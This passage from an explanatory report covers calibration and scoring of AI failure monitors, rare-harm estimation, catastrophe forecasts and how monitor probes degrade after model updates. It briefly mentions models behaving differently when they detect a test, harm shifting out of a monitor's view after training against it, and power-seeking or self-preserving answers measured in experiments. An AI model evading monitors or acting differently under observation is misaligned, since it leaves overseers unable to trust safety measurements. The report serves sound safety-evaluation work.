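where *f*ₖ is now the average forecast in the bin. For the raw scores it is

0.057 + 0.056 + 0.044 + 0.0385 + 0.0105 = 0.206.

On average, the raw scores are therefore about 21 percentage points away from the observed failure rates. This figure is easier to interpret than a reliability of 0.0653, which probably explains some of ECE's popularity. But ECE has several faults as a basis for choosing between forecasts.

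Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper score, because it does not reward informative forecasts. In a large sample, a constant forecast of the base rate has an ECE of zero, the same as a perfect forecaster. In a finite sample, the constant forecast can have a lower ECE, so a forecaster could improve their ECE by ignoring what the monitor detected. Suppose the five probabilities in the company's table are exactly right. On 2,000 new responses, they would still have an average ECE of about 0.0067 by chance, while stating 4 per cent every time would give about 0.0035, because one large bin is less noisy than five smaller ones.

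The same calculation shows the upward bias. The table's ECE on the 2,000 new responses was 0.007, almost exactly the value expected from a perfectly calibrated table. If the operator split each bin into four by monitor score, that expected value would rise to about 0.013, because rates vary more in smaller bins.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested the expected calibration error (ECE) on a simulated model that was perfectly calibrated by construction and had confidence scores distributed like those of a real image classifier. They drew a million samples of 200 cases each and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The ECE was systematically large, even though the true error was zero. For miscalibrated models, the bias can go either way, because gaps in opposite directions within a bin cancel. Kumar and colleagues add that the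 size of the overestimate can differ between models, so the bias may change which of two models looks better calibrated.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The Platt curve for the company's record is too high in the second-highest bin and too low in the top bin. Its ECE is about 0.006 with five bins and 0.002 if the operator merges those two bins. With a single bin it is zero, because the curve's average forecast equals the base rate. The raw scores' ECE stays at 0.206 however the bins are merged, because the scores are too high in every bin. In a test on synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that ECE with equal-width bins varied by up to 0.02 between 5 and 50 bins.

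ECE can also jump when the forecasts hardly change. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in detail. Suppose half of all responses fail and a monitor gives every response a failure probability of 0.5. Its ECE is zero. If it instead gives 0.501 to the responses that fail and 0.499 to the rest, and a bin edge lies at 0.5, the ECE rises to 0.499. The Brier score only falls from 0.25 to 0.249.

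Several corrections reduce the bias. A debiased estimator approximates how much of the gap in each bin is due to chance and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues propose a method that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and adds bins for as long as the observed rate rises from each bin to the next. They compared which of three recalibration methods they would choose for ten image classifiers under each measure. Using their measure led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true calibration error for seven classifiers, while using the standard ECE did so for three. They found the debiased estimator better for perfectly calibrated models and their own method better for miscalibrated ones.

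Roelofs and colleagues also recommend equal-count bins in general. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and the advice is less convincing for rare failures, because equal-count bins would put every score from 0.4 to 1 in one bin. ECE is not a proper score, even with corrections, so it can be used to describe a forecast but should not be used to choose between two forecasts.

### Better ranking, worse calibration

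*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), a study of language models answering physics questions, shows how far the measures can disagree. The study uses 155 families of four prompts, and the prompts within each family differ only in one irrelevant detail. In one family, every prompt gives an object's mass and speed and asks for its kinetic energy, but each mentions a laboratory floor of a different size. A computer algebra program checked that the detail could not affect the answer.

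The predictors estimated whether the model was sensitive to the detail, rather than whether it would answer wrongly. A family counted as sensitive if changing the detail cut the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families in the main set. The researchers compared predictors on 135 of these families. They tested each predictor on one family at a time, after training it on the others. One predictor used the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, and another was a probe on the model's hidden state (its internal activations) at layer 18. A third combined nine simple measurements, such as entropy and prompt length, and a fourth added the hidden state to those nine.

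| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | Skill | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine measurements | 0.705 | 0.229 | 0.08 | 0.106 |
| Entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.14 | 0.091 |
| Hidden state | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.18 | 0.104 |
| Nine measurements and hidden state | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.10 | 0.171 |

The skill column is calculated from the published Brier scores and the base rate of 70 in 135. Adding the hidden state to the nine measurements produced the best ranking but the worst ECE, and a worse Brier score than the hidden state alone. A likely cause is overfitting, since the combined predictor had thousands of inputs and only 134 families to learn from in each round. Recalibration might recover the lost skill but would need more families with known outcomes.

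The combination's better ranking also did not help at a fixed threshold. With thresholds set to flag 10 per cent of the stable families, the combination missed 71 per cent of the sensitive families and entropy missed 64 per cent. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a predictor can have a higher AUROC and still do worse at the threshold an operator would use.

Most of these differences are uncertain because there are only 135 families. A perfectly calibrated predictor with similar Brier scores and forecasts spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. The ECEs for entropy and the hidden state are therefore not evidence of miscalibration, and only the 0.171 is noticeably above that level. The hidden-state predictor had an ECE of 0.093 in one run and 0.104 in another.

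Mishra and colleagues handled the uncertainty in the ranking well by drawing 10,000 random samples of whole families, with replacement, and scoring both predictors on each sample. The hidden state's AUROC was 0.033 higher than entropy's, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the study does not show which ranks better. The gain from adding the hidden state to the nine measurements was 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137.

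### What to report

A reader can judge a set of failure probabilities only if the report on them contains at least the following:

- The definition of the failure, the unit, the number of cases and the number of failures. Ten thousand responses with 12 failures are a small sample for most purposes.
- A statement of which cases the developer used to train the indicator, to fit the probabilities and to test them, with no overlap between the test cases and the rest.
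- The Brier score on the test cases, next to the score of a constant forecast of the base rate, and the skill score that follows from the two. If failures are rare, the log score belongs here too.
- Reliability and resolution, so that the reader can see whether a low skill calls for recalibration or for a better indicator.
- A reliability diagram or its table. SpecsVerification's *ReliabilityDiagram*, a function for the statistics language R, returns the right columns: average forecast, observed frequency, limits of the consistency bar, number of cases and the edges of each bin.
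- Uncertainty intervals from resampling whole units, such as conversations or tasks. A comparison of two monitors needs an interval for the difference between them on the same cases.

If the report includes an ECE, it should also give the number and type of bins and the ECE that calibrated forecasts would get by chance on the same number of cases. For the company's 2,000 new responses, the report would give 0.0067 beside the 0.007.

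## Estimating failures too rare to fill a bin

The company's record contains 400 harmful responses, but an operator needs to estimate the probability of the most serious failures before the first one happens. Suppose none of the 10,000 responses gave working instructions for making a nerve agent. The observed rate of this failure is then 0 per cent in every bin, and the table cannot show how far above zero the real risk might be.

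### What a count of zero shows

If each response fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a failure rate of 3/*n* would produce at least one failure with about 95 per cent probability. The rule of three therefore takes 3/*n* as the upper limit on the failure rate when no failures have been seen. This limit is 1 per cent for the 300 responses in the top bin and 3 in 10,000 for the whole record. At the latter rate, the chatbot would still produce 300 sets of instructions a day if it wrote a million responses a day.

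To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 responses without a failure. If there is one failure, the operator needs about 474,000 responses to rule out the same rate. The responses must also be independent and correctly labelled. A grader with 99 per cent specificity would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the 300,000.

Counting failures can't tell us how far below the limit the true probability is. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a sample of ordinary size almost always contains zero failures, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

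An operator who wants a single estimate has to add a prior. The beta prior introduced earlier acts like *a* + *b* extra cases, *a* of them failures, so the estimate after no failures in *n* cases is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The first two priors in the table are standard choices meant to express no knowledge of the failure rate. The third represents a hypothetical expert whose initial estimate is 1 in 100,000.

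| Prior | *a* | *a* + *b* | Estimate after 300 cases | Estimate after 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 2 | 1 in 302 | 1 in 10,002 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 602 | 1 in 20,002 |
| Expert | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 430 after 300 cases and 110 after 10,000. More failure-free cases increase only the denominator, while the numerator comes entirely from the prior. The uniform estimate therefore stays about twice the Jeffreys estimate however many cases are added. An operator who reports such an estimate should also report the prior and the upper limit of 3/*n*.

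### Scoring forecasts of rare failures

Suppose the true failure rate *p* is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster states a probability *q* of 1 in 1,000,000. The expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), or about 0.000001 + 0.000999. This is only 0.1 per cent worse than if the forecaster had stated the true rate.

The expected log score of a perfect forecast is 0.001 × 6.91 + 0.999 × 0.0010 = 0.0079. For the forecast of 1 in 1,000,000, it is 0.001 × 13.82 + 0.999 × 0.000001 = 0.0138, which is 75 per cent worse. The next table adds other mistaken forecasts of the same event. Its last column gives the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used to compare estimates with known probabilities. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, this loss is *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

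| Forecast when the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Brier score worse by | Log score worse by | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 85% | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 18% | 6.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 75% | 992 |
| 0 | 0.1% | infinitely | infinite |

The Brier score, the log score and the Itakura–Saito loss are all proper, but they rank inaccurate forecasters differently. The Brier score penalizes a tenfold overestimate of the failure rate a hundred times as much as a tenfold underestimate. The log score also penalizes the tenfold overestimate more, although it penalizes extreme underestimates heavily. The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes the tenfold underestimate more, which suits an operator who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real danger.

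Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the choice of loss can change which estimation method looks best. They propose a family of proper losses with an adjustable exponent. One setting penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally when they are off by the same factor, and higher settings penalise underestimates more. A small added constant keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Their own method usually did best under the balanced setting. An older method did better under a setting that penalised underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

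No score can separate accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones without enough cases. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 cases. A forecaster who stated 1 in 1,000,000 would then score better than one who stated the true rate, under both the Brier and the log score.

### Oversampling the risky cases

An operator can estimate the rate of rare failures by sampling more heavily where they are more common and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose 1 per cent of the chatbot's responses concern chemistry, and 1 in 1,000 of these contains dangerous instructions, compared with 1 in a million of the rest. The overall rate is 1.1 in 100,000, so 10,000 randomly chosen responses would contain 0.11 failures on average.

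If the operator draws 5,000 responses from chemistry and 5,000 from everything else, the sample should contain about five failures. Chemistry makes up 1% of real use but half of this sample, so each chemistry response gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Each of the others gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Five chemistry failures then give an estimated failure rate of 5 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

This method, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average, but its variance can be very large. In the example, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the sample contains a failure from outside chemistry. One such failure would raise the estimate to about 21 in 100,000, roughly 19 times the true rate. Responses outside chemistry contribute 9 per cent of the true rate but 91 per cent of the variance. An operator who found only the five chemistry failures would calculate a standard error of 0.45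 per 100,000, but the true standard error is 1.5. If the operator had drawn only 100 responses from outside chemistry, each would have a weight of 99, and a single failure would raise the estimate to about 1 per cent.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the idea to the responses a model might give to one query. They alter the model so that it produces harmful responses more often, and sample from the altered version. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing response *x*, *q*(*x*) is the altered model's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* responses is

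(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*).

Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a multiple of the difference between its average activations on harmful and safe examples while it writes. The estimate becomes unstable if the altered model rarely writes the kind of harmful response that the original would write, because *p*/*q* is then very large for those responses. They therefore mix the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's, or return to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the queries to estimate which settings would give the lowest variance, and choose those.

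The method was tested on 313 harmful requests. In a preliminary test, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always picked the most probable token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it did so at least once for 74.0 per cent. (A judge model labelled the responses. If it mislabelled 1 in 10,000 refusals, it would wrongly flag at least one response for 63 per cent of the requests that the model always refused.) Importance sampling matched brute-force estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

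### Estimating without finding a failure

Wu and Hilton's 2024 study was an early attempt to measure how well such methods work for language models. It used a deliberately simple kind of failure, in which a small model with one, two or four layers received a random string of tokens and ranked a particular token first. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

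Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, needed no example of the event. It split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counted how many would produce the token. This works well only if the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

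Both kinds of importance sampling were more accurate than the decomposition, which was more accurate than a simple bell-curve extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that do not search for inputs that produce the output. For example, finding an input that gives one particular cryptographic hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the hash function's output as random. Their experiments covered only single-token outputs and inputs made of independently drawn tokens, and they note that real failures are more likely to involve long texts or actions.

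Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models two years later. The importance sampling methods often found no example of the rarest events and estimated their probability as zero, while the decomposition overestimated the probability of those events most. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of activations come within some distance of producing the token, a tenth of those come closer still, and so on for six steps, the probability is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. Between steps, the method discards the activations that fell short and makes varied copies of the rest. Its estimates were less biased than the decomposition's but more scattered. Because it draws the copies from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, its estimates can be badly wrong if extreme activations follow a different pattern.

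Researchers can check these methods only on events whose probabilities they already know. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), for example, compares methods on whether a response contains a given token, because precise reference probabilities exist for such events. Good results on these events do not guarantee accurate estimates for a harm that nobody has observed.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

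Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate whether a failure that did not occur in a small test will occur among many more queries after release. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in a randomly sampled response to that query. This probability can be above zero even if every response in the test was safe. A larger set of queries will usually include some with higher elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate the highest ones:

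1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find *S*, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative.
4. For *n* queries, set *S* = 1/*n* and solve for the expected top score: ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Convert the score back into a probability: *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

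The straight line comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One is the Gumbel family, in which the share of draws above ψ is 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)). For high scores this is close to e^(−(ψ−μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in ψ. The theory does not establish that elicitation scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues suggest that they do, by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls during training, and test the assumption with experiments.

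The forecast can rise quickly as the number of queries grows. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. If the second measurement had been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the last forecast would have been about 1 in 310, so a threefold error in the test can cause a fivefold error in the forecast.

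In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then computed the probability that Claude models would reply with a particular harmful sentence or, for the second row of the table, a key word from it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for larger sets, and compared their method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

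| Quantity forecast | Error of the Gumbel method | Error of the log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal curve, so it erred on the safe side more often.

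A model could give dangerous information in many ways that one specific sentence doesn't capture. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word. Their method correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. They also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their error in forecasting the share of such prompts was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal curve.

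These forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who study the model and change their approach would break this assumption, as would users who find new purposes for it. The experiments also extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries as in the test. A company that tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would have to extrapolate to a million times as many, which is a thousand times further than the experiments did.

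### Catastrophes with no record

There are no past cases of AI killing a large part of humanity to count, and no known distribution to sample from. Published probabilities vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites nine forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent, and a study in which 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes this spread as a sign that nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is.

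Some of the variation comes from different definitions of catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but the study counted $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of such an event by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid.

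The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such numbers should not be used in public policy because no validated method produces them. They make this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay they republished in 2026. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and the choice of comparison group may change the estimate by about 20 per cent. People have proposed comparing human extinction caused by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons addresses the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

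Probabilities can also come from a theory, as they partly do for asteroid impacts, which physics can model reliably. AI has no comparable theory, which leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not impose burdens on people based on guesses that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the expert panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions does not fully answer their objection, because a Brier score hardly changes when someone misjudges the probability of a rare event by a factor of a thousand.

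The Automatic AI Risks Outlook partly addresses this problem. According to Tim Harford's September 2026 article in the Financial Times, its AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and score the forecasts, and Harford suggests they may also learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Harford doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to start a serious discussion.

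The Forecasting Research Institute's survey contains a similar range of questions. Its median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, which can soon be checked against the FBI's figures. The same panel gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, a forecast that could take decades to score. The panel also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together, the two figures imply a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031, which can be checked sooner.

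Estimating the probability of the largest losses from smaller ones requires a stable relation between the size of a loss and its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI accident killing at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*k*). A toll of 800 million is 800,000 times as large as a toll of one thousand. If *k* is 1, an accident with at least that toll is also 800,000 times less likely, but if *k* is 0.5, it is only about 900 times less likely. We would therefore need to estimate *k* precisely from the smaller losses, and the same *k* would have to hold across nearly six orders of magnitude.

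It would also have to hold across different causes. An AI system that escapes human control could cause a catastrophe without first causing a series of ordinary accidents, so an estimate based on smaller losses could be too low. The estimate could be too high if early disasters led governments to impose effective safeguards, as some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected.

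The forecasters' skill would also have to carry over from small losses to large ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. The inference depends on conditional questions, such as how likely a billion deaths are if a thousand have already occurred. The essay also reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If one mistaken belief about AI affects all their answers, a hundred scored questions provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases would. Poor scores on the smaller losses would be good reason to distrust a forecaster's probability of catastrophe, but good scores would support it only as far as these conditions hold.

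## Whether the indicator has to be a physical state

The first doubt mentioned at the outset was that a monitor's score, unlike air pressure, does not measure a physical state. A sceptic could develop it into an argument with five steps:

1. Rain forecasts start from measurements of physical states, such as pressure and humidity.
2. Fixed laws link these states to rain.
3. The frequency of rain after a given reading therefore carries over from past days to future ones.
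4. A monitor's score comes from a trained model, and no fixed law links it to failure.
5. The frequency of failure at a given score therefore does not carry over.

Step 4 is true, but step 1 does not account for one of the most successful methods in weather forecasting, step 3 needs an extra assumption, and step 5 does not follow from step 4.

### What has to stay the same

The table for the company's chatbot assigns a 55 per cent probability of harm to responses that score 0.8 or more. This estimate stays correct as long as 55 per cent of such responses are harmful. Estimating the probability by counting past outcomes requires nothing else of the score, so the estimate's reliability depends on what keeps that rate constant.

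A fixed law would not be enough. Suppose a law fixed the failure rates in the top bin for ever, at 35 per cent for chats and 95 per cent for agent tasks. If agent tasks grew from a third of the bin to two thirds, the failure rate of the bin would still rise from 55 to 75 per cent. In general, for a score *s* and groups *g*,

P(failure | *s*) = Σ P(*g* | *s*) × P(failure | *s*, *g*).

A law can fix the second factor, but the first depends on which cases happen to arrive.

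The same is true of the weather. The physics of rain is identical in Niamey and London, but a table of how often it rains at each humidity level in one city would be wrong in the other, because the same humidity comes with different temperatures and winds. Step 3 therefore also requires the mix of these other conditions to stay roughly the same. At a single weather station it usually does, because the climate changes slowly.

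Other things besides physics can keep a failure rate constant. If the company changes neither the chatbot nor the monitor, and users keep sending the same mix of prompts, the failure rate at each score cannot change, even if nobody can explain its value. Unchanged software is steadier in this respect than the atmosphere, but companies rarely leave software unchanged for long.

### Two ways to use a weather model

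Meteorologists have two standard methods for turning the output of a forecasting model into a local forecast. William Klein and colleagues at the US Weather Bureau published the first in 1959. It relates observed local weather to other observed conditions, such as the pattern of air pressure. Forecasters then apply this relationship to the conditions that a computer model predicts for tomorrow. The method is called "perfect prog" (short for prognosis) because it treats the model's prediction as perfect.

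Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry described the second method in *The Use of Model Output Statistics (MOS) in Objective Weather Forecasting* (1972). The method relates observed weather directly to a computer model's predictions. They used it to forecast the probability of rain, surface wind, maximum temperature and cloud amount, among other things.

Suppose, for example, that it rains on 70 per cent of days when the humidity at a station actually exceeds 90 per cent. A computer model predicts such humidity too often, so rain follows only 50 per cent of its predictions. When the model predicts such humidity, perfect prog would forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, and Model Output Statistics would forecast the correct 50 per cent. If an upgrade then removes most of the model's bias, so that rain follows 65 per cent of such predictions, the perfect-prog forecast becomes nearly right without refitting,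 while the Model Output Statistics forecast is too low until someone refits it.

Step 1 of the objection describes perfect prog. Model Output Statistics instead uses a computer forecast as the indicator, including the forecast's errors. The US National Weather Service has relied on this method for decades. A table of failure rates by monitor score works the same way, and a new model version can make either one out of date.

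The work of refitting depends on which model changed. Meteorologists can run an upgraded weather model on past days and compare the results with the weather that followed. An operator who upgrades only the monitor can similarly rescore the 10,000 stored responses, whose labels stay the same. Upgrading the chatbot takes more work because the new version writes new responses that someone has to label.

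A numerical weather model solves physical equations, so its output has a link to the atmosphere that a monitor's score lacks. That link probably explains why the output is so informative, but not why the frequencies are correct. Model Output Statistics gives correct frequencies even for a badly biased model, provided that the bias stays the same.

### Credit scores

A credit score summarises a person's debts and payment history rather than a physical state, and no law of nature links it to default. Lenders still use it to measure the odds of repayment, and often scale it so that a fixed increase, such as 20 points, doubles those odds. Gupta and Ramdas showed in their experiment on credit card defaults that counting past outcomes also works on such data.

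The relationship between score and default can also change. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, who saw only a few reported figures, such as the credit score. Lenders therefore had less reason to consider other things they knew, such as how secure a borrower's job was. Among borrowers with the same reported figures, those who received loans became riskier. A statistical model fitted to the earlier loans underestimated defaults on the later ones, especially where the unreported information mattered most.

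Credit scores are a counterexample to the step from 4 to 5, since their frequencies carried over without a law for long enough to be useful. They also support the more modest worry that, when the link depends on people's behaviour, it can change because people have started to rely on the score.

### Activations are exact, but their meaning can change

A developer might try to answer the sceptic by using a probe on the model's activations. These are states of a physical machine, and a program can read them without measurement error, whereas a barometer measures air pressure with some error.

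A barometer, however, adds something to the other instruments, whereas activations, as noted earlier, are a fixed function of the text. Gao makes this precise. Let *O* be everything a frozen model has processed so far, *A* = *f*(*O*) its activations and *Y* the outcome. Anyone who knows *O* could work out *A*, so

P(*Y* | *O*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *O*).

Because *A* = *f*(*O*), the mutual information between *Y* and *A* given *O* is zero, and any alarm rule *h*(*A*) can be written as a rule about the text, *h*(*f*(*O*)). This result assumes a reader of unlimited ability who sees everything the model saw, including any hidden instructions from the developer.

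How much a probe helps a real, limited reader depends on the task. Gao compared monitors that read only text with monitors that also used activations, at thresholds meant to allow at most 5 per cent false alarms. Adding activations raised the share of high-stakes messages detected from 38 to 64 per cent, although the text monitor in that test used only simple word features. For predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, the share detected rose from 61 to 72 per cent, even though the text monitor included forecasts from a larger language model. Adding activations did not help detect unsafe actions by agents in AgentDojo, where the combined monitor caught one of 38 cases and the text monitor caught two.

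Exact readings also do not keep the same meaning when the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. The updates were quantisation (storing the model's weights with less precision to save memory) and fine-tuning (training the model further). The next table shows how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

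| Update | Probes with a large drop | Probes with AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with small added weights | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

Large drops were also more common for the private-information probes (57 per cent of tests) than for the refusal probes (8 per cent).

In most cases the activations still contained the information, but in a different direction. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested a repair that needed no labels, which involved running the same texts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, the threshold for success, in all 111 cases that needed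 repair.

These results show how well the probe ranks responses, not whether its scores are calibrated. An update that raised every score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged but move many responses into higher bins, so even a repaired probe needs a new count of outcomes in each bin.

### Why the link can break

Three other features of AI systems threaten a table of frequencies in ways that have no close parallel in weather forecasting.

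The first is that a developer can train the model on the indicator. Suppose the company retrains its chatbot to avoid responses with high monitor scores. The retraining may make the chatbot cause less harm, or it may make the chatbot cause harm that the monitor does not recognise. In the second case, failures move from the top bin to the bottom one, and the table's estimate of 0.5 per cent for low scores becomes too low. A hygrometer does not have this problem, because rain clouds do not adjust to its readings. A developer who wants to keep using an indicator as evidence should therefore keep it out of training, or at least recount the outcomes in each bin afterwards.

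Users also adapt. People who find that the chatbot blocks certain wording will try other wording, whether or not they mean harm. Similarly, the score in the mortgage case became less informative because lenders knew which figures investors would see.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a table of test cases may not apply to ordinary use. Cases from actual use avoid this problem, which is another reason to build the record from them.

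### Tests on new cases

Several studies from 2026 set an alarm threshold on one set of cases and counted false alarms on another. This is simpler than transferring a whole table of frequencies, because only the share of harmless cases above the threshold has to stay the same.

Estimating that frequency already takes a fair number of cases. Suppose an operator wants 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of harmless cases will set off the alarm. The most cautious choice is to put the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. This fails only if all *m* cases fall outside the highest-scoring 5 per cent of harmless cases, which has probability 0.95^*m*. That probability first drops below 0.05 at *m* = 59. For a limit of 10 per cent, 29 cases are enough. In an agent test on a customer-management website, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, so the procedure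 set no threshold, even though the AUROC was 0.87.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a guardrail that uses the similarity between an email assistant's reply and stored emails as a sign that the reply may be passing on a planted instruction. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors of planted instructions. The table compares the intended limit on false alarms with the rate on new cases.

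| Indicator | Intended limit | Rate on new cases | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for high-stakes messages (Gao) | 10% | 2.0% | The messages |
| Probe for coming refusals (Gao) | 10% | 6.4% | The requests |
| Probe for unsafe agent actions (Gao) | 10% | 18.7% | The users' tasks |
| Text monitor for the same actions (Gao) | 10% | 20.0% | The users' tasks |
| Text similarity, replies by GPT-6 Luna (Xiao) | 2% | 7.8% | Wording of requests, format of emails |
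| Text similarity, replies by GPT-6.1 Sol (Xiao) | 2% | 35.9% | Wording of requests, format of emails |
| Three detectors (Biswas) | 1% | 2.7%, 14.5% and 39.7% | Documents instead of single prompts |

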